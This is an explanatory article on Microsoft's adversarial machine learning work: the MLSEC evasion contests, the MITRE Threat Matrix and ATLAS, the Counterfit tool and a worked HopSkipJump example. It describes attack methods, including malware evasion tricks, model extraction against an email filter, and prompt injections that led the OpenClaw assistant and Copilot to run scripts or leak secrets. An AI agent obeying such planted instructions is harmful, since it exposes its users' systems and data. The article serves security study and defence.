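# Microsoft's work on attacks against machine learning: the MLSEC competition, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, Counterfit and the AI Red Team

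## Attacks on machine learning, and the contest Microsoft ran to study them

Machine learning systems are programs that learn their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use them to spot fraud, mail services to filter spam, and antivirus companies to detect harmful programs. Anyone who profits from a wrong answer has a reason to cause one, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how people do this and how to stop them. From about 2018, Microsoft set out to treat such attacks as a security problem, like viruses or network break-ins. Its public work had four parts: a yearly contest in evading detectors, a catalogue of attacks compiled with the research organization MITRE, a free testing tool named Counterfit, and a standing team that attacks Microsoft's own AI systems.

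In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. *Model extraction*, or model stealing, means building a working copy of a model by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Each input sent to a model under attack is a *query*, and an attack that needs fewer queries uses fewer resources and is harder to notice. An attacker with *black-box access* can send inputs and see outputs, but can't see the model's code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A *red team* is a group that attacks its own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

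Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are open to two more kinds of attack. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in text or images that the model will process, so that it follows them. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

### Tay, the taxonomy and the survey

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Two days later the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for its offensive posts, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In his statement, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users within the first 24 hours. He wrote that the company had built filters and stress-tested the bot before release, but he did not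 explain what he called its "critical oversight for this specific attack".

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) later classed the incident as poisoning. Tay trained on a fraction of its past conversations, so people who sent it abuse shaped its later output. They could do this with a Twitter account, without breaking into any system. Dark Reading's 2020 article on the company's work, *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, presented Tay as the event from which Microsoft learned that machine learning would bring its own threats.

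*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is a taxonomy that Microsoft staff wrote with researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. It lists eleven failures that an attacker causes and six that arise without one, such as a system being used in conditions unlike those in its training. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, in seven of the eleven attacks the attacker doesn't overstep any access rights in the usual technical sense, and sends inputs as a legitimate user would. In one of their examples, researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes, and security software that looks for intruders would not have detected them.

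Microsoft then turned the taxonomy into working documents for its engineers, including a "bug bar", a reference for deciding how serious a newly reported flaw is and how urgently to fix it. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it to supplement the bug bar Microsoft already used for ordinary software. It covers only deliberate attacks and describes nine kinds, with examples of the harm to a business. In one example, a company trains a model on futures data from a trusted website, an attacker breaks into the website, and the company has no way of knowing that its data is bad. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the bug bar gives each flaw a rating such as "critical" or "important". The bug bar's web page now also refers readers to a separate severity classification from the Microsoft Security Response Center.

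Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations outside Microsoft about how well prepared they were for attacks on machine learning. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and to someone responsible for security, though at smaller firms one person sometimes did both jobs. The main finding was that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and Microsoft still cited it in 2021 to explain why it ran a contest.

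The paper's detailed findings give a different count. Of the 28 organizations, 22 said they lacked the tools, three said they did secure their machine learning systems, and three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The headline figure of 25 seems to come from adding the government bodies to the 22. If so, it counts them as giving an answer they didn't give. The proportion is similar either way, at 89 percent (25 of 28) or 88 percent (22 of the 25 that answered).

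The sample left out startups, leaned heavily towards security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity and healthcare, and came mostly from the United States and Europe, as Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose organizations with fairly mature machine learning programs, which were probably better prepared than most, so if the result is biased, it may well understate the problem. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

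The interviewers also asked each organization which of eleven attacks would hurt it most. Ten picked poisoning, and one financial technology firm mentioned Tay by name. Six picked model stealing. Only two picked adversarial examples, the inputs an attacker crafts for evasion. (The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations, so the counts may be off by one.) Later research suggests that evasion deserved more attention. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a quantitative survey of practitioners, found both evasion and poisoning occurring in practice. The interviews are still a starting point for research of this kind, including the interview study in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

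### MLSEC, from 2019 to 2020

Microsoft chose to back a contest about evasion, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC). Hyrum Anderson and Zoltan Balazs organized the first one outside Microsoft in 2019, with the security company Endgame among its sponsors. Contestants received fifty malicious Windows programs and had to alter them so that three malware detectors would classify them as harmless. They had white-box access, meaning they could study the detectors' code and weights.

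The main difficulty was that the altered programs still had to work. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, a post that Endgame first published, points out that an image with one slightly changed pixel is still an image, while a program with one changed byte may not run. The post also warns that none of the three detectors was fit for real use. The organizers had set the thresholds so that all fifty files would trigger an alarm, which made two of the detectors raise false alarms on more than half of harmless files. Several contestants beat all three detectors completely.

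By 2020 both organizers had changed employers. Anderson was at Microsoft, which became a sponsor, and Balazs was at CUJO AI, a network security company. Microsoft, announcing the new edition, cited the survey and said it hoped to draw in researchers who knew how to fool image recognition but had never worked on a typical security threat. The contest now had a defenders' round as well. Entrants could build a malware detector with any data and any method, provided that it

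- raised false alarms on at most 1 percent of harmless files,
- caught at least 90 percent of malware, and
- gave its answer within five seconds.

In the attackers' round that followed, contestants again tried to get fifty malware files past the detectors. This time they had black-box access, and each query returned only a verdict of malicious or harmless. A sandbox, an isolated computer that runs suspicious programs and records what they do, checked that the altered files still behaved like the originals. Ties went to the contestant who had used the fewest queries, and contestants had to publish their method to win.

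About 60 people registered, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, which is Balazs's own account. Two submitted a valid defence, and five got at least one working file past at least one detector. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil reached the maximum score early in September and led until the final hours, when Ryan Reeves overtook them with fewer queries. The organizers declared Reeves the winner. During the publication step that the rules required, with Reeves's write-up in hand, Balazs realized that a bug fix had broken the sandbox check, so for the last five days the system had accepted every file as working, even files that crashed. Ceschin and Botacin went back to first place.

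### How PEberus worked and what beat it

The winning defence, PEberus, came from the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that began with the easiest attack. A Windows program file has parts that don't affect how the program runs but that a detector still measures, such as the padding between its sections or extra bytes at the end. An attacker can fill these with material from harmless software until the whole file resembles harmless software, without changing what the program does. The team uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between what the program does and what the detector measures.

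PEberus first applied simple rules to each file, looking for signs that someone had exploited the gap: padding that was not blank, an unusually large tail, or identical sections. Files that passed went on to six classifiers. Four were variants of EMBER, a published detector whose training data covers more than a million programs. The team removed features that are trivial to fake, such as the date stamp in a file's header. In the fifth classifier, extra content could raise the malware score but never lower it, so an attacker gained nothing by adding harmless material. That property generally reduces accuracy, and the team used the model only as an additional line of defence. The sixth matched files against signatures of well-known malware.

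Finally, PEberus kept a record of files it had already classed as malicious and rejected any new file that closely resembled one of them. This was aimed at attackers who repeatedly submit the same program with small changes. PEberus classed a file as malicious if any check flagged it, so an attacker had to get past every check at once. Such a design raises more false alarms, and the 1 percent limit on these restricted what the team could do. They considered recording every file, including harmless ones, to catch probing more reliably, but feared that the organizers' test files would then set off the alarm.

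Of the working files that got past at least one detector in the contest, 23 percent got past PEberus. The rival defence, built by Ceschin and Botacin, let through 58 percent, and the organizers' plain EMBER model let through 94 percent. The 23 percent is an average, and attackers' results against PEberus varied widely. An automated search that added harmless content got no files through. An attacker who signed the files with home-made certificates got 18 percent through. Ceschin and Botacin got all fifty through, using 741 queries.

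They had encoded each malicious program and placed it inside another one. PEberus inspected files without running them, so it found nothing to recognize. A detector that runs a program and monitors its behaviour might well have caught the trick, but Quiring and colleagues had decided against one because of the contest's five-second limit, so that rule contributed to the result. Quiring and colleagues also remark that most attackers relied on knowledge of malware and hardly at all on the theory of learning systems. Disguising a program's contents was a known way to evade malware scanners before anyone spoke of attacking machine learning.

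Balazs tested how well the contest's tricks worked against commercial products by using VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus engines at once. On average, 79 percent of the engines flagged ten of the original files, and 62 percent flagged the winners' altered versions. Packing the originals with an ordinary archiving program, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, lowered the figure to 53 percent. Ten files are a very small sample, and Balazs warns that comparisons on VirusTotal have known limitations.

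### The 2021 results and their arithmetic

The 2021 edition was larger. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports more than 120 registrants and six defences that met the entry conditions. This time the organizers banned programs that only unpack and launch a hidden original, and for the first time nobody got a perfect score against the malware detectors. The top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the fifty files past all six defences. Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and the defence, and Mosquera was runner-up in both. Mosquera's paper, *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, describes a defence with several layers and credits three of its rules to the PEberus team. Because the contest required publication, defenders could use good ideas from the previous year.

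The organizers wrote that the winning attack took one query for every two evasions, based on 600 queries over six models and 196 evasions. But 600 queries for 196 evasions is about three queries per evasion. The organizers' ratio is right only if the 600 counts each file six times, once for each model it went to. The winners would then have made 100 submissions, or about one for every two evasions. Mosquera also gives 600 as the winners' total, compared with 3,004 queries for Mosquera's own 167 evasions and 55,701 for the third-placed attacker's 115. If all three totals use the same unit, the winners used far fewer queries per evasion, whichever way queries are counted.

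The organizers also wrote that the best defences failed less than 0.2 percent of the time, over almost 90,000 submissions. Mosquera's numbers imply 162 evasions of the winning defence, or about 0.18 percent, which fits the claim. The second-place defence, with 193 evasions, failed slightly more than 0.2 percent of the time. But nearly all of those submissions were failed attempts, and an unskilled attacker who keeps trying makes every defence look stronger. A fairer measure is the share of possible evasions that a skilled attacker achieved. With fifty files and six detectors, 300 evasions were possible, and Ceschin and Botacin achieved 196, or 65 percent. Neither the 0.2 percent nor the 65 percent is comparable with the 23 percent for PEberus in 2020, which left out every file that fooled no detector.

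A contest this small can prove that an attack is possible, because one team getting fifty working files past a detector is enough. It is a poor guide to how robust a defence is, because the score depends on who attacks it, and in 2020 there were five contestants. It also cannot show how often a commercial product would fail, because antivirus companies supplement their models with lists of known files and other checks, which the contest's detectors largely lacked.

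A new track in 2021 dealt with phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. The organizers hoped it would attract people with no experience of malware, since web pages are easier to edit than programs. CUJO AI built seven detectors just for this track, each harder to fool than the one before. Contestants had to alter ten pages so that the detectors did not flag them but a browser still displayed them exactly as before. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* lists nine participants, compared with the 120 who had registered for the whole contest. Four of the nine scored the full 70 points. The best three needed 320, 343 and 608 queries, while CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about the system, had used about 5,000. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, hid each page in encoded form among lines from the Bible, so that its mix of characters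 looked more like ordinary writing.

### The last edition

In 2022 the organizers dropped the malware track, made the phishing track harder and added a face recognition track. Microsoft's part had shrunk. Anderson had moved to Robust Intelligence. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* names organizers from CUJO AI, Robust Intelligence and the security startup Adversa AI, and mentions Microsoft only as the maker of Counterfit, though Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* lists Microsoft as a collaborator.

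In the face recognition track, contestants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would identify each one as each of the other nine. The winner scored 89.999912 out of 90 and the runner-up 89.999494, a difference that is weak evidence of which attack was better. The organizers measured how closely the altered photographs resembled the originals but left that out of the ranking, and this time they left out the number of queries too. Contestants sent 891,640 requests to the face recognition system, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022*.

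The phishing track was more informative because CUJO AI had designed some of its new detectors to counter the tricks of 2021. It trained them on the page as a browser assembles it, as well as on the source text. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, first tried the approach that had won the year before and scored 20 points out of 80. They then found another way of mixing the phishing page with harmless content, scored 46 and took third place. Retraining had weakened the known attack, but a fairly modest variation restored much of its effectiveness.

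CUJO AI wrote afterwards that the malware track might return, but there is no public sign of any MLSEC since. Much larger events had already appeared. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reported that a machine learning security contest at the 2022 DEF CON hacker conference drew over 3,000 participants. MLSEC had used detectors built for the contest, but for the 2023 DEF CON, *AI Hacking Village at DEF CON This Year* (Schneier, 2023) listed Microsoft among seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that would open their own models to attack.

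## The catalogue of attacks written with MITRE: from the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

MLSEC dealt only with evasion attacks, on a few kinds of target. On October 22, 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which had a wider scope. It was a table of the ways people attack machine learning systems, with accounts of attacks that had worked.

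### A table for security analysts

The table follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a *technique* is a way of reaching it. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and logging in with a stolen password is one technique for it. Each tactic has a column, with its techniques in the cells underneath, and the columns run roughly in the order of an attack, from gathering information to doing damage. A real attack is a path across the table. A security team can go through the cells and ask whether it would notice someone trying each technique.

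The Threat Matrix put ordinary techniques such as phishing in the same table as techniques for fooling, corrupting or copying a model. Microsoft said this was because, in its experience, attackers combined the two. It had also found that attackers stole a model so that they could use the copy to work out how to evade the original.

Microsoft wrote the matrix for security analysts, who watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. Microsoft said academics had been warning about attacks on machine learning since 2004, but the analysts it surveyed generally thought the risk was futuristic. The matrix follows the format of ATT&CK, which many analysts already used, so they would not have to learn a new scheme. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine learning research at MITRE, said academics often study specific vulnerabilities, but analysts also need to see how these "play off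 one another". Eleven other organizations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff.

### The exercise on Azure

Seven of the case studies in the current data file from MITRE (2026) date from the launch, and one of them describes an attack by Microsoft on itself. Its Azure Red Team and Azure Trustworthy ML team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. Microsoft reported the exercise in a few lines on the project's *Case Studies Page*. MITRE later divided it into eight steps and gave each one a tactic. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of MITRE's record, has them in this order:

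| Tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the target model |
| Initial Access | Entered the network with a valid account |
| Collection | Found the model file and the necessary training data |
| Exfiltration | Copied both out by ordinary means |
| AI Attack Staging | Used them to craft inputs that the model would misclassify |
| AI Model Access | Reached the live service through an exposed interface for other programs |
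| AI Attack Staging | Sent the crafted inputs to check that they worked there too |
| Impact | Sent them again to evade the live model, and achieved its goal |

An analyst who had never heard of adversarial machine learning would recognize the first half of this attack as a routine break-in. The break-in also made the second half much easier, because with the model file on its own machines, the team could test as many inputs as it liked without querying the live service. MLSEC's winners in 2020 and 2021 had no such file and needed hundreds of queries.

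Stricter control of accounts and of the model file could have stopped the attack before its machine learning stage. A researcher asked to make the model harder to fool might never have checked who could download it. This is a good argument for Microsoft's choice of audience, but the evidence is limited. The *Case Studies Page* lists no published source for the exercise, and neither record names the service or gives the extent of the disruption, so outsiders can't check how serious it was.

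Another of the founding cases was an attack on Proofpoint's email filter that needed no break-in. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security found that the filter left its model's scores in the headers of messages. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in a message. The score they chose generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. From this copy they learned that words like "calculation" and "asset" earned high scores, while "software" and "unsub" earned low ones. They could then write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

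Pearce and Landers used model extraction to prepare an evasion attack, which fits what Microsoft had said about stolen models. They needed many more queries than the Azure team, but anyone who can send an email can make such queries. They also depended on Proofpoint leaking scores in the email headers. Without those scores, they would have had to learn from much poorer information, such as whether each message arrived.

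### Growth, and the turn to AI agents

In 2021 more organizations joined, and the matrix became MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, according to a glossary by Law. Counts from four later dates show how it has grown. They come from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and the training company CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*

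| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

By July 2026 there were 68 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so any such figure soon goes out of date.

The number of tactics has barely changed, probably because intruders have much the same goals whatever they attack. MITRE took 14 of the current 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from using a public service to knowing a model's internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model or crafting misleading inputs.

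Many of the recently added techniques concern AI agents, programs in which a language model can take actions such as sending email or running commands. In September 2025 MITRE added more than a dozen techniques, most of them about agents, that it had developed with the security company Zenity. In one, the attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, where it can affect later conversations. In another, the attacker gets the agent to send out private data with its own tools. In early 2026 Zenity contributed a technique for hiding an attack in traffic to an AI service. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to a joint project begun with companies in 2024.

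A list of a hundred techniques is hard to use if each looks equally pressing. In September 2025 MITRE therefore began to label techniques by "maturity", meaning the strength of the evidence that they work:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

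The label doesn't measure how common a technique is. A single incident is enough for "realized", and the ratings depend on which cases MITRE has. For example, MITRE rates searching journals for information about a target as feasible, but searching preprint servers, where researchers post papers before formal publication, as demonstrated. Attackers surely find journals just as easy to read. The ratings probably differ because MITRE has a case study in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks found their target's design in a preprint.

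### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw in February 2026 was its first attempt to respond to a new threat within days. OpenClaw, originally named ClawdBot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging accounts. MITRE (2026) examined it because it can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

The data file has four cases. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for the OpenClaw assistant exposed on the internet, some with no login at all, and took from them passwords and keys for other services. O'Reilly then published an add-on for the assistant that contained hidden instructions. Within eight hours, 16 people had downloaded and run it, but it only warned them. The company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker run commands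 on the user's computer. Researchers at HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that made the assistant run a script. The script planted further instructions that let the attacker keep sending commands to the assistant.

All four date from between January 25 and February 3, and MITRE published its investigation on February 9. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) counts seven new techniques in it. MITRE also looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) describes as the ones attackers rely on. Blocking one of these should let a defender stop several different attacks.

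The report refers to "critical incidents", but MITRE's data file classes all four cases as exercises. That seems right, since the people involved were researchers looking for flaws. The distinction is less clear for the add-on, which ran on the computers of 16 strangers who had not agreed to a test.

### How many of the attacks were real

When Microsoft launched the matrix, it wrote that it had seen "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over the previous four years, but it gave no figures. It cited two pieces of evidence for the increase, both of which record weaknesses rather than attacks. One was the first entry for a machine learning component in the CVE list, a public register of software flaws. The other was the first official warning that many machine learning systems can be made to misclassify.

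MITRE was more cautious on the same occasion. Charles Clancy, the head of its laboratories, said that "the risks of AI are often overstated" and that adversaries don't typically turn to AI first.

The seven founding cases give Microsoft little support. MITRE classes five as exercises, including the attacks on Azure and Proofpoint. One of the five is hardly an attack, since researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from published information. MITRE classes the other two as incidents. In one, a badly configured server let an outside researcher reach source code at the face recognition company Clearview AI. The *Case Studies Page* states that this involved no adversarial machine learning. The other, Tay, is therefore the only founding case in which people who meant harm attacked a model.

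Exercises still make up most of the catalogue, accounting for 50 of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 file. The other 18 are incidents, though some of them may not have been crimes. These include Tay, Clearview and a piece of malware whose prompt injection failed on every model the researchers tried. About 13 look like crimes or espionage, and in roughly eight of those the attackers didn't need to fool a model. They used stolen credentials, tampered with software packages, found unprotected servers, or used an AI service as a tool in an ordinary break-in.

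The remaining handful of incidents includes serious fraud. Two people in China fraudulently collected $77 million by using software that animated photographs of faces to get past a tax office's face recognition. In California, a man wore wigs to match the photographs on fake driving licences, passed an automated identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Neither fraud required knowledge of how a model learns. In another incident, the makers of phishing pages altered company logos by hand. The altered logos got past the part of a phishing detector that compares logos, but its other parts caught the pages.

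Microsoft had also cited an October 2019 forecast by the research company Gartner that through 2022, 30 percent of all AI cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. Checking this would require a definition of "AI cyberattack" and a count of all such attacks in those years, and ATLAS has neither. It lists six incidents dated 2020 to 2022, and four of them would qualify if the case of a man wearing a wig is counted as use of an adversarial sample. But MITRE collects cases because they involve attacks on AI, so that proportion can't be applied to attacks in general. The forecast was also weak evidence for Microsoft's claim, because it predicted a share of attacks and the total could have been very small.

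There may well have been more than 18 incidents. A company that suffers an attack has reasons to keep quiet, and the original rules for submitting a case required permission to share it. Many victims may also never find out that they were attacked. According to the *Case Studies Page*, machine learning systems in commercial use had "little to no logging and alerting". The catalogue therefore supports a more modest claim than Microsoft's, that many of these attacks are possible against real products and that a few criminals have profited from them. It doesn't show how often the attacks happen.

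### The case for an early catalogue

A catalogue can still be useful before the attacks in it are common. Rodriguez compared machine learning in 2020 with the internet of the late 1980s, when people were trying to get the network working and left security for later, with serious consequences. Microsoft hoped that analysts would use the case studies to run similar exercises in their own organizations. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports from experience that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

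The best support for this view comes from flaws that researchers found first. In 2025, Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a way to extract private data from the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending its user an email, which the user did not have to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A catalogue limited to actual crimes would omit EchoLeak, though a defender can learn as much from it as from a theft.

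The founding cases covered evasion, poisoning, copied models and ordinary software flaws, but not prompt injection, which now appears in much of ATLAS. The earliest prompt injection case in the file dates from January 2023. MITRE could add the technique without redesigning the table, which suggests that the format borrowed from ATT&CK has lasted better than the original selection of attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version of ATT&CK released on October 13 also includes techniques that focus on AI.

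MITRE runs ATLAS, and Microsoft is now one contributor among many. Cunningham and Dotter thank Microsoft along with 15 other organizations, several of them banks. Microsoft's security staff still provide material for case studies. They reported SesameOp, malware that received commands through OpenAI's API, and in 2026 they showed that a prompt injection could make an Anthropic coding tool reveal a secret key. Microsoft's products are also frequent targets, and at least a dozen of the 68 case studies involve one, from Tay and Bing Chat to Copilot.

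## Counterfit and the tools that followed it

In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free, open-source tool that analysts can use to try the attacks in ATLAS on real models. It began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one AI model, and Microsoft then turned it into a general tool that could attack many systems.

By the time of the release, Microsoft's red team was routinely using Counterfit to run techniques from the Threat Matrix against the company's live services. Microsoft was also trying it on models still in development. The routine use shows that the testers found the tool convenient, but the company gave no figures for what the tests uncovered.

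### A familiar tool for penetration testers

Organizations hire penetration testers to break into their systems. Many of these testers use Metasploit, a program with ready-made attacks on known software flaws. The tester picks a target and an attack, adjusts the settings and types a command to run it. Counterfit follows the same routine and uses similar terms, so testers could start using it without learning the theory of machine learning. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a security researcher's account of attacking an image model, calls the tool fast and easy to use but warns that users sometimes have to debug or change Counterfit's code.

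Microsoft took most of Counterfit's attack methods from other people's work. The first version was a layer over two existing libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. A user combines a *target* with an *attack*, which is a method from one of the libraries. The target is code that passes an input to a model and returns the model's output, so the rest of the tool can treat every model the same way, wherever it runs.

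The target and the attack have to work on the same type of data. Microsoft's project page, *Counterfit*, lists seven sample targets, including models that classify handwritten digits, classify film reviews and detect credit card fraud. It also lists 19 attacks on text, 13 on tables of numbers and 50 on images, though 31 of the image attacks are everyday alterations such as cropping, blurring or adding an emoji. The HopSkipJump attack works on images and tables, so a user can run it against the digit and fraud models but not the film review model.

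### How HopSkipJump works

The sample code on the project page runs HopSkipJump against the credit-fraud model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced the method, which needs only the label that the model gives each input, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". The attacker has a payment that the model labels as fraud and wants the smallest change that will get it labelled as legitimate.

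Each payment is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. The *decision boundary* separates the points that the model labels as fraud from those it labels as legitimate. The attack goes as follows:

1. Start from any input that the model already labels as legitimate.
2. Test the point halfway between this input and the original payment. Keep halving the gap between the closest legitimate and fraudulent points until they almost touch, which locates the boundary.
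3. Make many small random changes to the point on the boundary, and use the labels to estimate which direction leads most directly into legitimate territory.
4. Take a step in that direction. If the model labels the new point as fraud, halve the step and try again.
5. Return to step 2, searching between the new point and the original payment.

The estimate in step 3 is an average:

$$\text{direction} \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

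Here $x$ is the point on the boundary, $B$ is the number of random changes, each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\delta$ is the small distance moved. The value of $\phi$ is +1 if the model labels the changed point as legitimate and −1 if it labels it as fraud, so the formula reverses directions that lead to "fraud". The parts of the directions that run along the boundary tend to cancel out, leaving an arrow that points away from it. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches the true direction as $\delta$ shrinks. In practice they also subtract the average value of $\phi$ from each value, which makes the estimate less noisy when the point is slightly off the boundary.

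As an invented example of one round, suppose a payment has only two numbers, and the model labels it as fraud when three times the first plus four times the second is more than 115. The attacker doesn't know this rule. The original payment is (20, 20), which gives 140, so the model labels it as fraud. The attacker starts from (20, 10), which gives 100, so the model labels it as legitimate. By repeatedly halving the gap between the two payments, the attacker finds the boundary at (20, 13.75), which is 6.25 from the original.

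The attacker now raises and lowers each number by 0.1, which takes four queries. Both increases produce "fraud" and both decreases produce "legitimate", so the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[-(1,0)-(0,1)+(-1,0)+(0,-1)\big]=(-0.5,\,-0.5)$$

This means lowering both numbers equally. The ideal direction lowers them in the ratio 3 to 4, so the estimate is rough but useful. A step of 6.25 that way leads to about (15.6, 9.3), which is legitimate. Searching from there back towards the original finds the boundary again at about (18.0, 15.2), now only 5.2 from the original. The closest possible point is 5 away, so one round has removed most of the unnecessary change. (The real algorithm picks its directions at random, and uses 100 of them in the first round and more in later ones.)

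Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. On one model that classified small colour photographs, the median distance between the altered and original images was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. A distance of 0.56 means that colour values changed by an average of less than 3 on a scale of 255. With an earlier method, Boundary Attack, the median distance was 2.78 after 1,000 queries. Larger photographs needed more queries, and the results were still improving after 25,000.

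Counterfit's tutorial asks users to find out roughly how many queries it takes to evade the fraud model. For the digit model, Dheekonda's edits to the tutorials, *Users/rdheekonda/cleanup (#84)*, include sample output in which HopSkipJump made the model read a 5 as a 3, using 24,552 queries in 7.6 seconds. The attack's settings were not chosen to save queries, and the tutorial invites users to find better ones. Still, the winners of MLSEC 2021 reported using 600 queries for their whole attack. Thousands of queries are easy to run against a model on the tester's own computer, but each query to a bank's model might be an attempted payment. Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat a large number of similar queries as a sign of fraud.

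### From altered numbers to working files

MLSEC's contestants had to keep their altered programs working, but HopSkipJump doesn't check for this. Many detectors first reduce an object to a list of measurements, called features. A malware detector might record a program's size and how many sections it has. HopSkipJump could then return a list that gives the number of sections as 3.7. Even if each number is possible by itself, there may be no program that matches them all, or the only matching programs may not run.

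Researchers call the list of measurements the *feature space* and the real objects the *problem space*. When Microsoft launched Counterfit, it quoted Matilda Rhode of Airbus as saying it was vital to understand where "feature space attacks can be realized in the problem space".

Bank fraud raises the same difficulty. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, explain that fraud detectors use a few features that each combine a lot of information, which makes the usual attacks hard to apply. For example, a customer's average spending over a month depends on many payments, so a thief can't set it directly. Counterfit's credit-fraud example is therefore a good demonstration of the algorithm, but weak evidence that a thief could use the algorithm against a bank.

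MLSEC 2021 was a small test of Counterfit's usefulness on real files. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced a bonus prize in each of the two attack tracks for the highest-scoring entry that built on Counterfit. CUJO AI lists Kevin Yin as the bonus winner in the malware track, behind the first- and second-place entries, and lists no bonus winner in the phishing track. If the organizers applied the rule as written, neither of the top two malware entries used Counterfit. One contest can't settle the tool's value, but the top two entrants evidently did better with methods made for the contest's files.

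In December 2021 Microsoft extended Counterfit to accept web pages and Windows programs as inputs. This let users submit a whole file instead of a list of numbers, but an attack on a program must still use only changes that leave the program working. The project page now lists no sample target or attack for either format.

The update also added attacks other than evasion, namely model extraction, *model inversion* and *inference*. Model inversion reconstructs information about the training data from a model's outputs, while inference attacks can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Some of the new attacks required access to the model's internals. On the same day, Microsoft published a framework for assessing the security risks of AI systems, from data collection to backups. It warned that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies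 the problem in practice". Microsoft's exercise on Azure, which began with an ordinary break-in, supports that warning.

In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE released Arsenal, an add-on for Caldera, MITRE's program for automating simulated attacks on computer networks. Arsenal used Counterfit's library of attacks, so a security team could test techniques from ATLAS alongside ordinary break-in techniques.

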